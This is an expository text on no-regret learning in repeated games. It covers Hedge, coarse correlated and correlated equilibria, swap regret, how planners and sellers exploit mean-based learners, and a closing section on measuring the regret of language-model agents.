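In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The game's *value* is the smallest average loss the agent can guarantee with a fixed mixed strategy. Both players ran Hedge in the derivation of the minimax theorem, but the agent's half of the argument works against any opponent. With N actions and T rounds, Hedge therefore keeps the agent's average loss at most √(ln N / 2T) above the value, and the agent doesn't need to compute the strategy that guarantees the value.

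In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win counts as a loss of 0, a tie as ½ and a defeat as 1, the value of the game is ½ per round. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's expected total loss is therefore at most 5,074 against any opponent. If the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, always playing paper would give a total loss of about 4,500, so Hedge's is at most about 4,574. An agent that picked moves uniformly at random would have an expected loss of 5,000 against any opponent, including this one.

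### When every player has low regret

In other games the players can gain or lose together, and we can infer less from low regret about what each of them gets. Low regret still limits how often each combination of actions can occur. Imagine a mediator who picks one of the past rounds at random and privately tells each player to repeat what they did in it. If nobody has any regret, no player could gain by committing in advance to a single action instead of listening. Play with this property is called a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that players have no regret exactly when their past play forms such an equilibrium. If two players with 10 actions each run Hedge for 10,000 rounds, neither could expect to gain more than about 0.011 per round by committing.

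Nash equilibrium is a stricter standard because it also requires the players to randomize independently. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can compute a Nash equilibrium in every game, so simple learning rules can't reach one quickly in every game either.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can be poor for everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Liu and colleagues note, the only one is mutual defection. (Players with low policy regret have more possibilities. Arora and colleagues prove that their average play approaches a larger set, which contains every coarse correlated equilibrium.)

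Low regret doesn't even rule out actions that are always a mistake. Suppose two radio stations each choose one of two channels every day. Both earn 1 if they choose different channels and 0 if they clash. Each can also switch on a free amplifier, which adds 0.4 to its earnings whatever the other does. The stations leave their amplifiers off and swap channels every day, so each earns 1 a day. A station that had stayed on either channel with its amplifier on would have clashed half the time and averaged 0.9. Neither station has any regret, yet each could have earned 1.4 a day by swapping channels as before with its amplifier on.

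*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that a coarse correlated equilibrium may consist entirely of *strictly dominated* actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is possible for low-regret algorithms to play only these actions. The proof uses algorithms chosen for this purpose. For example, each station could follow the daily schedule while its regret stays low and switch to Hedge if its regret rises.

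Hedge itself would soon turn the amplifier on, because leaving it off falls another 0.4 behind every day. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) proves a more general result for *mean-based* algorithms, which almost never choose an action whose past total is clearly behind that of the best action so far. If the play of two such agents converges, neither keeps using an action that is dominated given what the other actually plays.

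In some games, even the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is tolerable. When drivers choose among routes whose delays rise linearly with traffic, their total delay in any such equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum. But this limit holds only if every coefficient in the delay formulas is nonnegative. Piliouras and colleagues show that a formula fitted to data can have a negative coefficient and still give positive delays, and that total delay can then be any multiple of the minimum.

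### Averages that settle and play that doesn't

Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get −6 if they tie. The players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's last move. Starting from rock against scissors, they cycle forever through the six combinations that aren't ties. The average play converges to an equilibrium, but the moves never settle. The players average 0 each over the cycle, which is better than the −2 they average in the only Nash equilibrium, where they pick each move a third of the time and tie in a third of the rounds.

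Hedge belongs to a family of algorithms called follow-the-regularized-leader. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that under these algorithms a Nash equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby play only if every player has exactly one best reply. That excludes every equilibrium in which players randomize, including the one in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for learners with partial information.

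Play can even be chaotic. Piliouras and colleagues construct six-player games with two actions per player, in which everyone follows a continuous-time version of Hedge. The average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium while the strategies themselves move chaotically. This happens only from special symmetric starting points. In simulations with slightly different starting points, play ended up in one of several cycles.

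### Swap regret

Ordinary regret doesn't register the radio stations' mistake because it compares their play only with repeating a single action for the whole game. *Swap regret* measures what an agent could have saved by replacing each action, every time it was used, with the best single substitute for that action. A station could have replaced "channel 1, amplifier off" with "channel 1, amplifier on", and likewise for channel 2, so its swap regret is 0.4 a day.

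If every player's swap regret is sublinear, average play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, if a mediator privately told each player which action to take, no player would expect to gain by disobeying, as long as the others obeyed.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn Hedge into an algorithm with low swap regret. An agent with k actions runs k copies of Hedge, one responsible for each action:

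1. Each copy recommends a distribution over all k actions.
2. The agent looks for a distribution p with a special property. Drawing an action from p must be equivalent to drawing a copy from p and then drawing an action from that copy's recommendation.
3. The agent draws its action from p. Afterwards, the copy for action a receives every action's loss multiplied by p(a).

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. Copy A recommends A with probability 70%, and copy B recommends A with probability 20%. The agent then plays A with probability 40%, because 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. A distribution p that satisfies this condition always exists, because every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution.

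The agent's loss is the sum of the copies' losses, thanks to step 2. The copy for A has low regret against any single action, so replacing A with that action everywhere would have saved little. Adding up the k bounds gives

swap regret ≤ k√(T ln k / 2).

For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 1,073, ten times Hedge's bound on ordinary regret. Hartline mentions a refinement that lowers the bound to 2√(kT ln k), which matters when there are many actions. With 1,000 actions and a million rounds, the refined bound is about 166,000, while the simple bound is 1.9 million, which is useless because it exceeds the number of rounds.

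Dagan and colleagues, and separately Peng and Rubinstein, published methods in 2023 and 2024 that avoid this growth with the number of actions. Piliouras and colleagues point out that the number of rounds these methods need grows exponentially with 1/ε, where ε is the average swap regret the agent wants to reach, so halving ε roughly squares the number of rounds. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) proves that when there are about as many actions as rounds, even an oblivious adversary can force any method to have swap regret of order T/log³ T, which is nearly linear.

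### How a planner exploits Hedge

Suppose the opponent is a planner who knows how the agent learns. The natural benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the planner could earn in a single round by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the agent choose its best reply.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a planner can get arbitrarily close to this value against any low-regret learner, under mild assumptions. The planner simply repeats the strategy, and the learner finds the best reply. Against mean-based learners such as Hedge, EXP3 and follow-the-perturbed-leader, the planner can sometimes earn much more. The table is a version of their example, with the planner's payoff first and the learner's second:

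| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the planner announces Bottom with probability above ½, the learner replies with Mid. At ½ or below, the planner gets at most 0 on average, whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

In a repeated game, the planner can play Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner follow whichever action has the highest total so far, with the first tie going to Left:

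| Round | Planner | Totals of Left, Mid, Right before the round | Learner | Planner gets | Learner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | 0, 0, 0 | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Top | 0.1, −1, 0 | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Top | 0.2, −2, 0 | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Top | 0.3, −3, 0 | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Top | 0.4, −4, 0 | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | Bottom | 0.5, −5, 0 | Left | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | Bottom | −0.5, −4, 0 | Right | 2 | 0 |
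| 8 | Bottom | −1.5, −3, 0 | Right | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | Bottom | −2.5, −2, 0 | Right | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | Bottom | −3.5, −1, 0 | Right | 2 | 0 |

The planner earns 8, or 0.8 per round. From round 6 on, Mid is the learner's best reply, but the learner avoids it for the rest of the game because it did badly in the first half.

The same plan works against Hedge. Over 10,000 rounds, with η tuned for payoffs between −1 and 1, the planner earns about 7,850. The learner still does well by the usual standard, regret. Its regret is under 30, well within its bound of 148, because Mid and Right would both have earned exactly 0 over the whole game. But its swap regret is about 4,000, because it would have done better playing Mid in most of the rounds in which it played Right.

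Deng and colleagues prove that low swap regret removes the planner's extra gain. If the learner has low swap regret, each action it played was nearly the best reply to the planner's mix of moves over the rounds in which the learner played that action. The planner could have announced that mix in advance and received the same reply, so it can't have averaged much more than the Stackelberg value. In the example, a Blum–Mansour learner's copy for Right gives little weight to the first half, because the learner rarely played Right then, so the copy soon recommends Mid.

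Ordinary low regret is enough protection in a constant-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. It is also enough when the learner has only two actions, because its swap regret is then at most the sum of its regrets against each action.

The protection may take a long time to work. Hartline gives a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the planner gains 1 each time the learner makes a mistake that lowers the learner's own payoff only slightly. If each mistake lowers it by 0.01, a swap regret of 50 over 10,000 rounds could let the planner gain 5,000.

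### Selling to a learning buyer

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, had already found this weakness in auctions. A seller offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for it is drawn independently at random each round. Suppose the value is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. A seller who posts a fixed price can earn at most 0.5 per round on average. If the buyer chooses bids with EXP3 or another mean-based algorithm, the seller can earn almost 0.75 per round, the item's average value to the buyer.

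The seller begins by giving the item away to high bidders. Because high bids have been so profitable, the buyer keeps making them, even above his own value. Later the seller charges high prices, and the buyer keeps paying until his losses have used up his earlier gains. He ends with almost no profit but low regret. The same auction works for any distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know the distribution.

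Braverman and colleagues call this auction "somewhat unnatural". In common formats, bidding above one's value never benefits the buyer, so a buyer can rule out such bids from the start. Against a buyer who does, the seller does best by charging winners what they bid and lowering the minimum price over time. This can still earn far more than a fixed price, though not the buyer's whole surplus. Braverman and colleagues also describe a low-regret algorithm against which the seller can do no better than a fixed price.

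The threat is relevant to real markets. Braverman and colleagues cite a study by Nekipelov and colleagues in which most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with low-regret learning.

### Learners that a planner can't manipulate

With several learners, low swap regret for each one no longer guarantees protection from manipulation. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers on an online marketplace whose owner tries to profit from the way the sellers' algorithms learn. If every seller has low swap regret but the sellers can't share secret random numbers, the owner may still gain by changing its strategy over time.

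Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that jointly prevent this, whatever the owner's payoffs. They steer average play towards outcomes in which the owner uses a fixed mixed strategy and the sellers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves in response, so the owner gains nothing in the long run by adapting. All the sellers have to use the prescribed algorithms, although an extended version preserves each seller's low swap regret if another seller defects. The algorithms also have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can be computationally hard. Collina and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithms can combine joint protection with low regret in every game.

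Without budgets, low swap regret gives a learner both low regret and protection from manipulation. But according to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), a learner with limited funds can't guarantee low regret against an adversary. The paper therefore uses two separate requirements, protection from manipulation and low regret during any stretch in which the opponent's behavior is stationary.

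Low swap regret can also help a planner who doesn't know the best strategy to announce and has to find it by experimenting on the learner. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) reports that against one mean-based algorithm, getting close to the Stackelberg value takes a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions. Against any learner with low swap regret, the planner still can't get more than the Stackelberg value, but it can get close in polynomially many rounds.

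Regulators may also be able to use swap regret. Some pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between sellers. Hartline describes a proposal to define competitive behavior as low swap regret, which a regulator could check from a seller's data without proving collusion.

### Language models as players

A language model has no regret bound, so researchers have to measure its regret. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) measured it in online learning tasks and repeated games, including six standard types of game in which the players' interests are not strictly opposed. Since a finite experiment can't show how regret grows over an unlimited number of rounds, the study used a framework for judging whether the measured growth was sublinear. It found cases in which the models' regret grew linearly.

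The study then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to minimize regret directly, and showed that this can produce an online learning algorithm. The language models the study tested date from early 2024 or before, so its measurements are weak evidence about current ones. Even a model that did well on every test would have shown low regret only on the sequences and opponents tested.
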